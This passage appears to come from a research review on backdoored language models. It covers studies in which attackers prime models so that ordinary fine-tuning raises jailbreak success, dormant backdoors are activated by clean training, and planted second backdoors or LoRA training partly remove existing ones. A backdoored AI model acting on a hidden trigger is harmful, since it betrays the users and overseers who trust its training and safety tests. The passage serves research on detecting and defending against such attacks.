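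Attackers can also prepare a model so that clean fine-tuning activates harmful behavior. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) did this with image classifiers. *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) did it with language models by simulating a user's fine-tuning during the attack's training. Before fine-tuning, 3.1% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the compromised Llama-3.2-3B model. Fine-tuning it on one of four ordinary datasets raised the rate to between 55.5% and 94.7%, compared with 11.0% to 42.7% for the normal model after the same training.

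Fine-tuning can even activate an attack that was not designed for it. In *All-in-One* (2026), 100 steps of training on WikiText, which is encyclopedia text, raised the ASR of a dormant backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B to 93%. With coding instructions, the ASR was 14% after 200 steps and zero after 400, so the result evidently depends on the data. In both studies, though, the attacker built the dormant behavior into a complete model, whereas sanitizing leaves a residue that the attacker did not design.

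Later training can also remove a backdoor. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a second, known backdoor in models that already had one. This erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Others survived in full or in part, or their triggers began to produce the new payload. Training the model to ignore the second trigger then removed almost all the surviving backdoors. In one repaired model, words related to the original trigger still appeared in the middle layers. This is only weak evidence of a hidden backdoor, because the same words had been prominent in the poisoned model even without the trigger.

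Clean LoRA training after merging may not remove what is left of a backdoor. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, found that such training often leaves existing backdoors in place, partly because its updates are much weaker than the weights they would have to override. The backdoors they studied were in a model's original weights and may be harder to override than the remains of a small adapter.

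None of these experiments fine-tunes a sanitized LoRA adapter on clean data alone and then tests the old trigger. Fu and Gao already have the adapters and prompts for this test. The natural comparison would be the untouched base model given the same training. Until someone runs the test, a user who plans further training can avoid the uncertainty by starting over from the base model, or can at least repeat every safety test after training.
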